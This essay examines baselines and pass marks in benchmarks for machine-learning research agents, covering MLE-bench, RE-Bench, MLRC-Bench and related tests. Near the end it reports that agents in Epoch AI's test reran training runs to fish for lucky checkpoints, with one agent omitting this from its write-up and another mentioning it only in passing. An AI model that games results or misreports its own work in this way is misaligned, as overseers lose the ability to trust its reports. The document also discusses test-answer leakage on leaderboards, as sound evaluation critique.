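The comparison has to be at equal accuracy or equal running time. A numerical solver can always run faster on a coarser grid, with larger errors, so without this rule a method could appear to be orders of magnitude faster than itself, as McGreivy and Hakim note. Suppose a solver takes 100 seconds to reach an error of 0.1%, and a neural network takes one second but has an error of 5%. The network looks 100 times as fast. But if the solver takes half a second on a coarser grid and also has an error of 5%, the network is slower at that accuracy.

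The standard method must also be efficient for the equation in question. Some articles used a solver much slower than the best available, and one used a program for two-dimensional problems on a one-dimensional problem. Three articles reported a comparison with a weaker baseline in the abstract and a comparison with a stronger baseline later in the text.

Of the 76 claims, 60 (79%) broke at least one of the rules, two were doubtful, and 14 used a strong baseline. The articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller speed-ups, so the largest speed-ups were the least reliable.

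McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons from ten articles with better baselines. In nine of the ten, the new baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the old one, and in seven it beat the machine-learning method. They chose mainly highly cited articles on fairly simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The 79% is less open to this objection, because the review set out to cover every article that met its criteria. They also gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure, but the verdicts still depend on two people's view of what counts as an efficient method.

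Slow starter code inflates speed-ups in the same way, though the motives may differ. A researcher with a new method has a reason to prefer a weak baseline, while agent benchmark developers may not have spent time on a strong one.

### When a fixed script passes

Tasks scored pass or fail also need a simple baseline. In ALFWorld, a text game, an agent does household jobs such as finding a bowl, cleaning it and putting it in a cabinet. Trained agents complete about 90% of the games, which researchers have taken as a sign that they respond to what they observe.

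Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, wrote a script with no language model in it. It searches the places where an object most often lay in the training games, checks at each stop only whether the object is there, and then carries out a fixed series of actions. The script solved all 134 games in the set with unfamiliar rooms. The best trained agent they tested solved 91.8%, and it still solved 74.6% when they blanked out every description of what it could see. (The list of permitted actions gave away where the object was.)

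The agent isn't worse than the script under all conditions. When Chen and Chen made 30% of the attempts to handle an object fail without warning, the script's success rate dropped to 33.6% because it never checked the outcome of its actions, while the agent's fell only to 87.3%. Adding one such check brought the script back to 100%, so even the harder version can be solved with little more than a fixed routine. A success rate of 90% is not strong evidence of perception when a lookup table scores higher.

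Comparing agents with simple programs can also show that part of a benchmark's score range means little. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 30 language models design drones by running experiments in a simulated world with hidden causes. The best model's drones survived 68.0% of the time, compared with 78% to 85% for the best possible designs, depending on the scenario. Simple programs without a language model did about as well as the weaker agents, so those agents' experiments and reasoning evidently added little, even though their survival rates were far above zero.

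### What a checklist asks for

Some of this could become routine if benchmark makers followed a checklist. BetterBench, by Reuel and colleagues, gives a benchmark 15 points for each criterion it meets in full, 10 for each it meets in part, and 5 for each it mentions but doesn't meet. Two of the 14 design criteria are reporting random performance and reporting human performance.

None of the 14 requires the score of a simple model. A sentiment benchmark could earn full points by reporting that guessing scores 50% and people score, say, 95%, without mentioning that a bag-of-words model scores almost 90%. A new system at 88% would then seem to have closed most of the gap between guessing and human performance, even though it does slightly worse than a model that ignores word order.

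The checklist also gives points for reporting the random level, which is useful under any scoring rule. Huang and colleagues reported it for imdb, but no item on the checklist would reveal that their pass mark was low.

Reuel and colleagues applied the checklist to 24 benchmarks and found a more basic gap. The makers of 14 had neither run the same model several times nor reported any statistical uncertainty. In such cases, comparing an agent with a simple model is of limited use, because nobody can tell whether an agent that scores one point higher has really done better.

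### The limits of simple models

The pass mark depends on which simple model the benchmark makers choose. On the illustrative House Prices scale, an agent that has to beat the random forest by 10% must explain 88% of the variance in prices. If it has to beat the boosted model by 10% instead, it must explain 92%. Neither choice is unreasonable, since ChatGPT wrote both programs in one conversation.

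A fixed recipe removes some of this freedom. The tuned forest in AMLB follows the same procedure on every task, so the researchers could not weaken it where that would suit them. Such recipes are harder to find for data other than tables. Gijsbers and colleagues left free text out of AMLB and limited the number of image tasks, because other methods suit those better. For fluid equations, McGreivy and Hakim say that choosing the right solver takes expertise, background knowledge and effort, which is presumably why so many of the articles used the wrong one. A task such as BabyLM, which had no settled standard, may have no simple model that everyone would accept.

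A good simple model can also raise the baseline accuracy above 90.9%, where a ten per cent gain is impossible because it would require accuracy above 100%. Benchmark makers who adopt a stronger baseline therefore have to change the threshold, for example to any gain clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Baselines should get stronger as the tools available to agents improve. *MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that picks a suitable machine-learning library, looks up its tutorials and writes code that uses it. With three hours per task, the agent won six gold and two silver medals on 21 Kaggle competitions. Many of the other tasks were beyond the libraries available to it. Once an agent can call a tool like AutoGluon, beating a random forest may show only that it can install software and read the instructions. A fairer baseline is the same tool,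 run with its default settings and the same time limit.

Benchmark makers can keep old scores comparable by fixing the tool's version and time limit, but this baseline will slowly become too easy to beat. They also have to check whether the tool was developed using the benchmark's datasets. Gijsbers and colleagues excluded Auto-sklearn 2 from their main ranking because its developers had tuned its search strategy on hundreds of datasets, including many in the benchmark. An agent's language model may have the same advantage on House Prices, a public dataset old enough that the model's training data probably included other people's solutions.

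## MLE-bench: human leaderboards as the reference point

A simple model shows whether an agent has improved on a routine first attempt, but not how the agent compares with people who worked hard on the same problem. Kaggle's rankings of past entrants allow that comparison for thousands of competitions. Chan and colleagues at OpenAI built MLE-bench from 75 of these competitions and released it in October 2024. The benchmark grades an agent by where its score would have placed among the human entrants, and provides no starter code for the agent to improve on by ten per cent.

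### How an agent enters a finished competition

Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 completed competitions. They excluded those organised by ordinary users, because their quality is less reliable, and screened the other 586 by hand. They kept 75 and rated 22 of them as low in complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution in under two hours. They rated 38 as medium and 15 as high. The 22 low-complexity competitions also form a cheaper version, MLE-bench Lite.

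Kaggle often keeps test-set answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, MLE-bench uses a new test set made from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. The agent has up to 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. It can check the file's format any number of times, but the checker returns no score. A program on the evaluators' machine then scores the file with the competition's metric and compares the result with Kaggle's final ranking.

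Detecting Insults in Social Commentary, one of the Lite competitions, is scored by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports a median human score of 0.778 and cut-offs of 0.791 for bronze, 0.823 for silver and 0.833 for gold. An agent that scored 0.80 would earn a bronze medal. A ten per cent gain over guessing would give 0.55, far below the median entrant, while the same gain over the median entrant would give 0.856, above the gold cut-off.

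### Medals as the pass mark

MLE-bench applies Kaggle's medal rules to all 75 competitions, including some in which Kaggle awarded no medals.

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Best 40% | Best 20% | Best 10% |
| 100–249 | Best 40% | Best 20% | Best 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Best 100 teams | Best 50 teams | Best 10 teams, plus one for every 500 that entered |
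| 1,000 or more | Best 10% | Best 5% | Best 10 teams, plus one for every 500 that entered |

MLE-bench's main score is the share of attempts that earn a medal of any colour, which can be calculated whatever metric a competition uses. An attempt without a valid submission counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues wanted a demanding measure, and they note that only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different competitions. They also report how often an agent beats the median entrant, which is a lower bar.

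### The MLAgentBench scaffold on Kaggle

Chan and colleagues tested three scaffolds with OpenAI's GPT-4o, including a slightly repaired version of the MLAgentBench scaffold and AIDE, which the company Weco AI designed for Kaggle competitions. AIDE keeps a tree of candidate programs and improves them until time runs out. The researchers also ran AIDE with o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model.

| Scaffold and model | Valid submission | Above the human median | Any medal |
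|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench scaffold, GPT-4o | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| AIDE, GPT-4o | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| AIDE, o1-preview | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% |

An agent can evidently produce working programs without producing many competitive ones. The MLAgentBench scaffold made three attempts at each competition, 225 in all. About 100 produced a valid submission, of which four beat the median entrant and two won a medal. With the same model, AIDE made only slightly more valid submissions, but about 26% of them beat the median, compared with 4% for the MLAgentBench scaffold.

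The best model in MLAgentBench averaged a 37.5% success rate under the ten per cent rule, almost fifty times the 0.8% in MLE-bench. This illustrates the gap between the two success criteria but doesn't measure it, because the models and most of the tasks were different, and an agent in MLE-bench has to write the whole program itself. To measure the gap, someone would have to score the same runs by both criteria.

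Some of the scaffold's failures had little to do with how strong the competition was. It often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, although it was told to use the full 24 hours. It also tried to read files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once).

### The leaderboard since 2024

The 16.9% for o1-preview was the best result at release and is now only of historical interest. OpenAI keeps a public table of results, and a copy with entries up to February 2026 shows how quickly they rose. (Its figures for the 2024 agents differ slightly from those in the paper.)

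| Agent | Model | Date | Time limit | Lite | All 75 | Known leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | October 2024 | 24 hours | 35.9% | 17.1% | |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | September 2025 | 12 hours | 68.2% | 35.1% | |
| PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | 24 hours | 80.3% | 61.3% | |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 12 hours | 80.3% | 61.3% | |
| LoongFlow | Gemini 3 Flash | February 2026 | 24 hours | 77.3% | 62.7% | Yes |
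| Disarray | Several models | February 2026 | 24 hours | 90.9% | 77.8% | Yes |

The last column marks agents whose developers say they used leaked information about the test answers. This is possible because MLE-bench is graded locally. Unlike Kaggle entrants, anyone who runs it has the answers to the private test on disk, along with a program that scores submissions against them.

The dispute became public when hundredwz (2026) submitted the LoongFlow result in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. LoongFlow evolves its programs, keeping and modifying those that do well. A commenter pointed out that scores on the private test guided this search, so the agent learned more about the answers the longer it ran. The commenter wanted a separate leaderboard for such entries. Another replied that many developers publish no code, so nobody can tell whether their agents do the same. A maintainer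 answered that code is optional but that the table shows who has released it. OpenAI accepted the entry and then added a leakage notice.

Choosing by test score inflates a result even without any learning. Suppose an agent has 100 equally good programs whose test AUCs vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The highest-scoring program will on average score about 0.0125 above its true level, which is more than the difference between silver and gold on Detecting Insults. Nobody has published how much the flagged agents gained in practice, and LoongFlow's total is only 1.3 points above that of the best unflagged agents.

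*Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026) reports that by May 2026, Disarray's result was in a separate table and OpenAI had paused submissions. The submission states that its agent, Orze, saw no signals from the test, and it reports medals in 20 of 22 competitions. But it replaces one competition on the official list, the New York taxi competition, where Orze got no medal, with Spaceship Titanic, where Orze won gold. The submission attributes this to an error in the grader. On the official list, the figure would be 19 of 22, or 86.4%. The results come from a single run instead of the recommended three.

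Other developers count medals differently again:

- *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports medals in 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72.0%, but this counts a competition if any of three runs won a medal. The official rate averages over runs. For comparison, o1-preview's rate rose from 16.9% to 34.1% when Chan and colleagues allowed it eight attempts.
- *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports medals in 77.3% of the Lite competitions for an agent that had built up a store of skills over several rounds. The same agent starting cold managed 40.9%. The paper's copy of the public table, from June 2026, has Famou-Agent 2.0 at 80.3%.
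- *Praxist* (2026) compares agents only with others run on the same hardware and declines to set them beside the public table, whose entries follow different conventions.

### A new test and an old ranking

In *Agent K*, the supplement to the paper on their agent of the same name, Grosnit and colleagues object that a high rank on a new split may not correspond to a high rank on the original private test. *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) calls the comparison biased for the same reason and proposes a smaller benchmark of recent competitions.

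Chan and colleagues anticipated the problem. They checked that the sample file from each competition scored about the same on the old and new tests, and report that sample and gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the human ranking. The sample file is a weak check because it usually holds placeholder values, and a constant prediction scores about the same on any two tests with similar proportions of each answer, even if one is much harder for a real model. A better check would be to rerun a range of old human entries on the new split and see whether they rank in the same order.

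OpenAI's list of known faults in MLE-bench includes a speech recognition task whose new split doesn't separate speakers, so the test set may include voices from the training set. In Random Acts of Pizza, one field reveals the outcome, which makes perfect prediction trivial, and files in three other competitions leak test information. OpenAI has postponed the fixes to a second version to avoid invalidating existing results.

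A small mismatch matters most where the human scores are close together. In the tabular competition of December 2021, the median score was 0.953 and the cut-offs for all three medals round to 0.956. If the new test were easy enough to raise scores by a third of a percentage point, a median entry would win a medal. OpenAI lists this leaderboard and two others as crowded. The new split can also put the agent at a disadvantage, because it usually trains on about a tenth less data than the humans had.

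### What a human rank leaves out

A Kaggle ranking records scores but not the time or hardware used to achieve them. Entrants often have weeks or months, can usually submit up to five times a day, and see a public score each time. The agents in the first MLE-bench tests had 24 hours and no score from the grader. Kaggle offers free use of a graphics processor, but many entrants use their own hardware, and nobody knows how much. So a bronze medal can't be converted into hours of expert work, a conversion Anthropic attempted for speed-ups.

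The entrants' skill is equally uncertain. On House Prices, ChatGPT's untuned random forest beat more than half of a field that included many test runs. Suppose half of the 1,000 teams in a competition never made a serious attempt, and those teams finished at the bottom. A bronze would then mean a place in the top 20% of serious teams rather than the top 10%, and the median entrant would be the weakest serious one.

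How an agent ranks against humans also depends on which competitions are chosen. Weco AI claimed that AIDE beat more than half of human competitors. Chan and colleagues found that the models available at the time of that claim would beat the median on MLE-bench only about 10% of the time, and they took this as evidence that MLE-bench's competitions were harder.

Old competitions also have published solutions, which a language model may have read in training. Chan and colleagues tested whether this affected GPT-4o's results. They measured how well the underlying model predicted the text of each competition's page and its popular discussion posts, and found no link between this familiarity and performance. They then rewrote all 75 descriptions to hide where they came from, and the medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. This is fairly good evidence that memorisation didn't inflate GPT-4o's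 results, but it doesn't apply to newer models, which may have memorised more. Chan and colleagues also found that GPT-4's base model could recite rows from Kaggle's Titanic dataset.

Even an agent that has memorised nothing can use methods that did not exist when the humans competed. In *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance*, Agent K reached medal level 29 times, but only 19 times after Grosnit and colleagues excluded submissions using models released after the competition's deadline. The true advantage is probably larger than this drop suggests, because the agent still had newer knowledge of how to use old models. Fang and colleagues add that past entrants also had weaker hardware.

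The mix of medals on MLE-bench may be another sign of this. A human field of 1,000 teams has 12 golds, 38 silvers and 50 bronzes. AIDE with o1-preview won gold in 9.4% of attempts, silver in 4.1% and bronze in 3.4%. Agents may win medals mainly where current methods far outperform the original field, although crowded leaderboards would have a similar effect.

More recent competitions would reduce these problems, but their rankings no longer reflect human work alone. NVIDIA describes how a competitor won a Kaggle contest in March 2026 by guiding language-model agents, with a final entry that combined 150 models selected from 850.

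### Medals of the same colour

Kaggle's cut-offs are meant to make a medal worth about the same in every competition, but the share of entrants who win one varies widely. A bronze requires finishing in the top 40% when there are 200 teams, but in the top 10% when there are 1,000. The table shows gold cut-offs taken from *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) for four competitions, next to the scores that are ten per cent better than guessing.

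| Competition | Teams | Rank needed for gold | Guessing | Ten per cent better | Gold cut-off | Gain of gold over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting Insults (AUC) | 50 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.833 | 67% |
| Tabular, May 2022 (AUC) | 1,152 | 12 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Statoil Iceberg (log loss) | 3,330 | 16 | 0.693 | 0.624 | 0.114 | 84% |
| LMSYS Chatbot Arena (log loss) | 1,688 | 13 | 1.096 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 10.2% |

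Gold went to the top 10% of teams on Detecting Insults and to the top 0.5% on Statoil Iceberg. The Statoil gold wasn't necessarily harder to win, because a small field of mostly specialists can be harder to beat than a large field of mostly beginners.

The last row is an exception to the earlier arithmetic on random baselines. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a user would prefer, or whether the user would call it a tie. People's preferences are hard to predict, so even the best teams scored close to random guessing. Here a ten per cent gain over a random baseline would nearly earn a gold medal. Unlike a fixed percentage, human results show how much improvement is realistic on a given dataset.

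Medals still give no credit for improvement that falls short of a medal threshold. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) studies smaller models that win medals in only one or two competitions, so their medal count stays flat when they improve in the others without reaching a medal. That paper and *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead use the leaderboard percentile, which is the share of human competitors the agent beats. Percentiles give credit for progress at every level, but on a crowded leaderboard a trivial gain can move an agent past hundreds of teams. They also don't correct for who entered the competition.

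### Agent K and the title of Grandmaster

Kaggle gives its highest title, Grandmaster, to competitors with at least five gold medals. In November 2024, Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level* that Agent K had earned the equivalent of six gold, three silver and seven bronze medals in 65 competitions. They avoided the problem of new splits by submitting the agent's predictions to Kaggle, which scored them on the original private test sets.

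But Kaggle had not awarded medals in all of these competitions. At least three of the six golds came from contests that offer no medals, two in its Playground series and one on film reviews. Two others came from contests with only 37 and 41 teams, and the smaller was apparently a final project for a university course. Grosnit and colleagues explain in a footnote that they wrote Grandmaster "level" because they had applied the medal rules to all types of competition, for humans as well as the agent. Their 65 competitions also exclude any that Agent K failed to set up or enter, whereas MLE-bench counts such failures against the agent.

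The same paper also gives a much more modest estimate. It rates Agent K against 5,856 human competitors using a version of Elo, the chess rating system, and places it in the top 38%. That is comparable to Kaggle's Expert grade, two grades below Grandmaster. Unlike a medal tally, the rating takes an agent's bad results into account as well as its best ones.

Chan and colleagues had made a similar comparison a month earlier. They noted that o1-preview averaged seven golds on MLE-bench, more than a Grandmaster needs. They cautioned against taking this literally because some of the competitions award no medals, the data and grading differ slightly from the originals, and the agent has newer tools than the human competitors had.

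Grosnit and colleagues later revised their paper and dropped "Grandmaster" from its title. The new version covers 81 competitions and separates official medals from inferred ones. Four of the nine golds it reports are from competitions that award medals, one short of the five required to become a Grandmaster. Agent K's rating is now in the top 18% of 7,311 competitors, slightly above the median for Masters, the grade below Grandmaster.

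The revised paper also addresses the suspicion that Agent K was repeating solutions from its training data. In two contests that ended after the language model's training cutoff, the agent beat more than 88% of participants. This is some evidence of real ability, but both contests belong to the Playground series, and a rank just inside the top 12% of a large field would not earn even a bronze medal.

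## RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench: how much of an expert's gain the agent achieves

A Kaggle ranking doesn't show how long the entrants worked or what hardware they used. Benchmark makers can measure what people achieve under known conditions by recruiting experts, giving them the same starter code as the agent, and stopping them after a fixed time. METR did this for RE-Bench, released in November 2024. Others take the expert result from a research competition or a published paper. Many of them then report the share of the gap closed, which is the agent's gain over the baseline divided by the expert's gain.

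### The formula

With *b* for the baseline, *s* for the agent's score and *e* for the expert's:

share of the gap closed = (*s* − *b*) / (*e* − *b*)

An agent that leaves the starter code unchanged scores 0, and one that matches the expert scores 1, or 100%. US AISI used the same formula when it reran the MLAgentBench tasks, but replaced the expert's score with the best leaderboard score or the metric's maximum.

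The formula works whether higher or lower is better, because the signs of both differences flip together. For the same reason, it gives the same answer for accuracy and for error rate, which relative gain does not. If an agent raised the accuracy on WiGesture from 93.94% to 96.97% and an expert reached 98%, the agent would have closed 75% of the gap on either metric. The metric doesn't need a natural zero either, so the formula also works for rank correlations. (It doesn't settle whether to measure running time in seconds or in halvings, which gave very different shares in the earlier example of a 100-second program.)

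### RE-Bench: 61 experts with eight hours each

RE-Bench has seven tasks, which METR calls environments. In *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with METR's Neev Parikh, the host of The Cognitive Revolution sorts them into three kinds: making a program faster, lowering a model's loss, and raising a model's win rate. For example, the agent may have to optimise a GPU kernel, repair a corrupted model, or fine-tune a language model to answer questions. In each environment, the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1.

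METR also recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts, about ten per environment. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) report that 82% of the attempts scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. So about 13 attempts made no gain over the starter code, and about 17 scored 1 or higher. A score of 1 is therefore well above what a typical expert achieves in eight hours, and an agent that scores 0.5 is not necessarily half as good as an expert.

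In 2024, whether experts or agents scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Each 32-hour score was the best of several shorter attempts, which for the experts meant four attempts of eight hours each. An expert who spent all 32 hours on one solution might have done even better.

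"Four times as high" also depends on the starting solution. Suppose the starter code has an accuracy of 0.50, and after two hours the experts have reached 0.52 and the agent 0.58. The agent's gain is then four times the experts'. If the starter code had scored 0.40 instead, the same two results would give a ratio of only 1.5. The ratio is least stable when the experts are still close to the baseline, as they will be if they have spent most of the two hours reading the code.

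Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* cites RE-Bench as evidence that AI systems had not surpassed experts on eight-hour coding tasks in AI research. This was correct, but it omits that the agents outperformed experts at two hours.

### What has happened to RE-Bench since

RE-Bench later became part of a larger set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how the organisation combined it with other software tasks to estimate how long a task, in human working time, AI models can complete. For this purpose METR converted each run's score to a pass or a fail. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists the pass rates from METR's run logs, including these:

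| Model | Share of RE-Bench runs that passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 9.2% |
| o3 | 19.3% |
| GPT-5 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.4% |

The list omits the pass mark, so these rates show how quickly agents improved but not how close they came to the reference solutions. A pass mark hides partial progress, too. No model from 2024 passed in more than a tenth of its runs, although agents built on such models had outscored experts at two hours. The rates are also uneven, as expected with only seven tasks. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex passed in 25.0% of its runs, a lower rate than the older GPT-5's.

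The larger set did not stay difficult for long either. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that the best models of early 2026 could reliably do all but about a dozen of its tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls it "nearly saturated". In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

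### A weak baseline still inflates the score

When an expert's result sets the top of the scale, the score still depends on the starter code at the bottom. Suppose an expert reaches an accuracy of 0.95 and an agent reaches 0.88.

| Baseline | Agent's gain | Expert's gain | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 84% |
| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 53% |
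| 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 30% |

Every row uses the same agent program and the same expert program. Any simple model might achieve much of the gain from 0.50 to 0.85. A baseline of 0.50, which is chance level on a balanced yes-or-no task, counts that gain for both the agent and the expert, so the agent appears to achieve most of the expert's gain.

The formula can be rewritten to show why this happens:

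share of the gap closed = 1 − (*e* − *s*) / (*e* − *b*)

The agent scores 0.07 below the expert (*e* − *s*) whatever the baseline. A weaker baseline makes this shortfall a smaller fraction of the gap between baseline and expert, so the agent's share of the expert's gain rises towards 100%. The share is most sensitive to the baseline when the baseline is already close to the expert. Raising the baseline from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the share by less than half a percentage point, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.86 lowers it by almost eight.

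Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* provides a real example. Its agents worked on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible. The starter program needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. The contest's leaderboard lists the same starter program at 3,250 steps. The figures differ because Prime Intellect applied a stricter statistical test before accepting a result. The last column of the table shows the shares with the leaderboard's figure as the baseline.

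| Model | Steps needed | Share closed from 3,290 | Share closed from 3,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 2.5% |

Changing the baseline by 1.2% hardly affects the best model's score but removes more than two-thirds of GPT-5.5's. The top of the scale is also uncertain, because the human record had been claimed but not yet accepted. If that record also needed 40 more steps to pass the stricter test, Fable 5's share would be 86.8%.

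Even so, the share of the gap is more informative here than the ten per cent rule. The human record is a relative gain of only 21%, so a ten per cent gain is almost half of what people achieved after much effort. Fable 5 and Opus 5 would pass the ten per cent rule. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 would both fail it, even though one closed over four times as much of the gap as the other.

### MLRC-Bench: the winning entry as the expert

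Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) didn't have to recruit experts for *MLRC-BENCH*, because they took their expert results from competitions at machine-learning conferences. They chose seven competitions on open research problems, where applying a standard method should not be enough. The organisers' baseline method scores 0 and the top human entry scores 100.

The agent may edit only the folder that holds the method, and can test on development data as often as its limits allow. The evaluators then take the version with the best development score and run it once on hidden test data. If the original test data were unavailable, the researchers made a new split and, where they could, reran the winning human solution on it. Rerunning it avoids a weakness of MLE-bench, which compares agents' scores on new splits with human scores on the original ones.

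The agents used the MLAgentBench scaffold and had eight trials per competition, each with up to 50 steps and five hours (twice as much for the rainfall task). The table shows the percentage of the gap closed in the best trial for three of the five models tested.

| Competition | Gemini-exp-1206 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict rainfall from satellite images | 43.1 | 14.6 | 47.5 |
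| Find the phrases that trigger hidden behaviour in a language model | 12.9 | 39.9 | 10.4 |
| Make a model forget part of its training data | 5.6 | −94.7 | −18.0 |
| Merge several language models into one | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Recommend a shopper's next product | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Locate actions in videos | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Learn new image classes from a few examples | −1.1 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Average | 9.3 | −5.2 | 5.4 |

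The best average, 9.3%, came from a Gemini model from December 2024, so it is weak evidence of how current agents perform. The rainfall task supplied two-thirds of Gemini's total, and without the first two rows its average would be 1.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents did well on rainfall because similar solutions are easy to find online.

The second row's baseline was easier to beat because, as the researchers note, the organisers' method for finding trigger phrases was "essentially making random predictions". A large part of Claude's 39.9% there may come only from replacing guesswork with a method that works at all, so it may not be comparable to GPT-4o's 47.5% on rainfall, although the scores are close. We can't tell how large that part is from the scores alone, because they include no reference point between the baseline and the winner.

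Claude came first or joint first in four of the seven competitions, but had the lowest average of the five models because of one score of −94.7. On that task, its program first trained a model to do badly on the data it was meant to forget, then retrained it on the rest. Zhang and colleagues think separating these two phases damaged the model. The task's development data were CIFAR-10 photographs and its test data were faces, so a method could also do well in development and fail on the test.

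The share of the gap has no lower limit, so benchmark makers have to decide how to count very bad results. If Zhang and colleagues had counted negative scores as zero, as US AISI did, Claude would have averaged 9.0% and Gemini 9.5%. This makes the two models look more alike, but it hides that Claude's program performed much worse than the starter code.

Zhang and colleagues also counted a trial as a success if it closed at least 5% of the gap. By this measure, ideas from human experts made success more likely over repeated trials. Yet the average share of the gap that GPT-4o closed fell from 5.4% to 3.5% when it received such ideas, mainly because its best rainfall result dropped from 47.5% to 12.3%. The success rate doesn't reflect that drop because both results are far above 5%.

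### Epoch AI's test: rediscovering a recent method

Much stronger agents also struggled when the baseline was good and the gap consisted of a single research idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test of whether an agent can invent a training technique that improves a model as much as a technique from a recent paper. The paper's technique is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

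The researchers picked two models whose training data did not include the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and cut them off from the internet. Each agent had 3,000 GPU hours and a strong existing method to improve on. It had to come up with ideas, implement them, run experiments and decide when to stop. The researchers then compared each agent's improvement over the existing method with SDPO's.

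On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but Sol's method made training much slower. Its share was 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains that came only from repeated runs. Fable 5's method did not improve on the existing one.

Both agents reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. The share of the gap calculated from an agent's own report will therefore be too high.

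Part of the difficulty was implementing the idea. Newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a method derived from a partial version of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments.

An agent can get a low share on this test and still have a good training program, because it started with one. Suppose a model scores 40 before this stage of training, 60 with the existing method and 70 with SDPO, and that an agent's method reaches 61.5. The agent has closed 15% of the gap between the two methods. Measured from the untrained 40, it would have closed 72%, but almost all of that gain would come from the existing method, which other people developed. A test of invention should therefore measure from the existing method. This test covers only one technique and two models, so Sol's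 15% is a rough figure.

*ResearchGym* applies a similar design to five papers. It supplies the code, data and older methods from each paper's repository and withholds the new method. An agent using GPT-5 beat the supplied methods in only one of 15 evaluations, by 11.5%. In a single run, however, it beat the solution from one of the papers.

### Narrow gaps and noise

A strong baseline leaves less room between the two ends of the scale, so small random differences become large ones. If an agent's accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.005, the effect on the share of the gap is as follows:

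| Gap between baseline and expert | Variation in the share (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.1 points |
| 0.10 | 5 points |
| 0.01 | 50 points |

With a gap of 0.01, an agent that made no real improvement could easily appear to have closed half of it. The baseline and expert scores vary too. If the benchmark makers ran each program only once, with the same variation, the expert's program would score below the baseline about 8% of the time. The denominator would then be negative, and better agents would get lower scores.

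An average share of the gap also depends mostly on the tasks where the expert barely beat the baseline. A difference of 0.01 between two agents' scores is worth about 2 percentage points on a task with a gap of 0.45, but 100 points on a task with a gap of 0.01. Average relative gain has a similar weakness, since it depends mostly on the tasks with the weakest baselines.

The best remedy is to measure the noise first and exclude tasks on which it is comparable to the gap. Prime Intellect accepts a record only if the average loss over eight training runs on fixed random seeds beats the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand times. Because the agents can't choose the seeds, they can't keep rerunning a program until it passes.

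Random variation in the agent's choices is harder to remove. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the best one after 24 hours if it looked promising. Fable 5's best result after 24 hours was 3,010 steps, which closed 41% of the gap, and it took 8.7 days to reach 81.7%. The published percentages therefore come from a selected run with a generous time limit.

### Hurried experts and scores above 1

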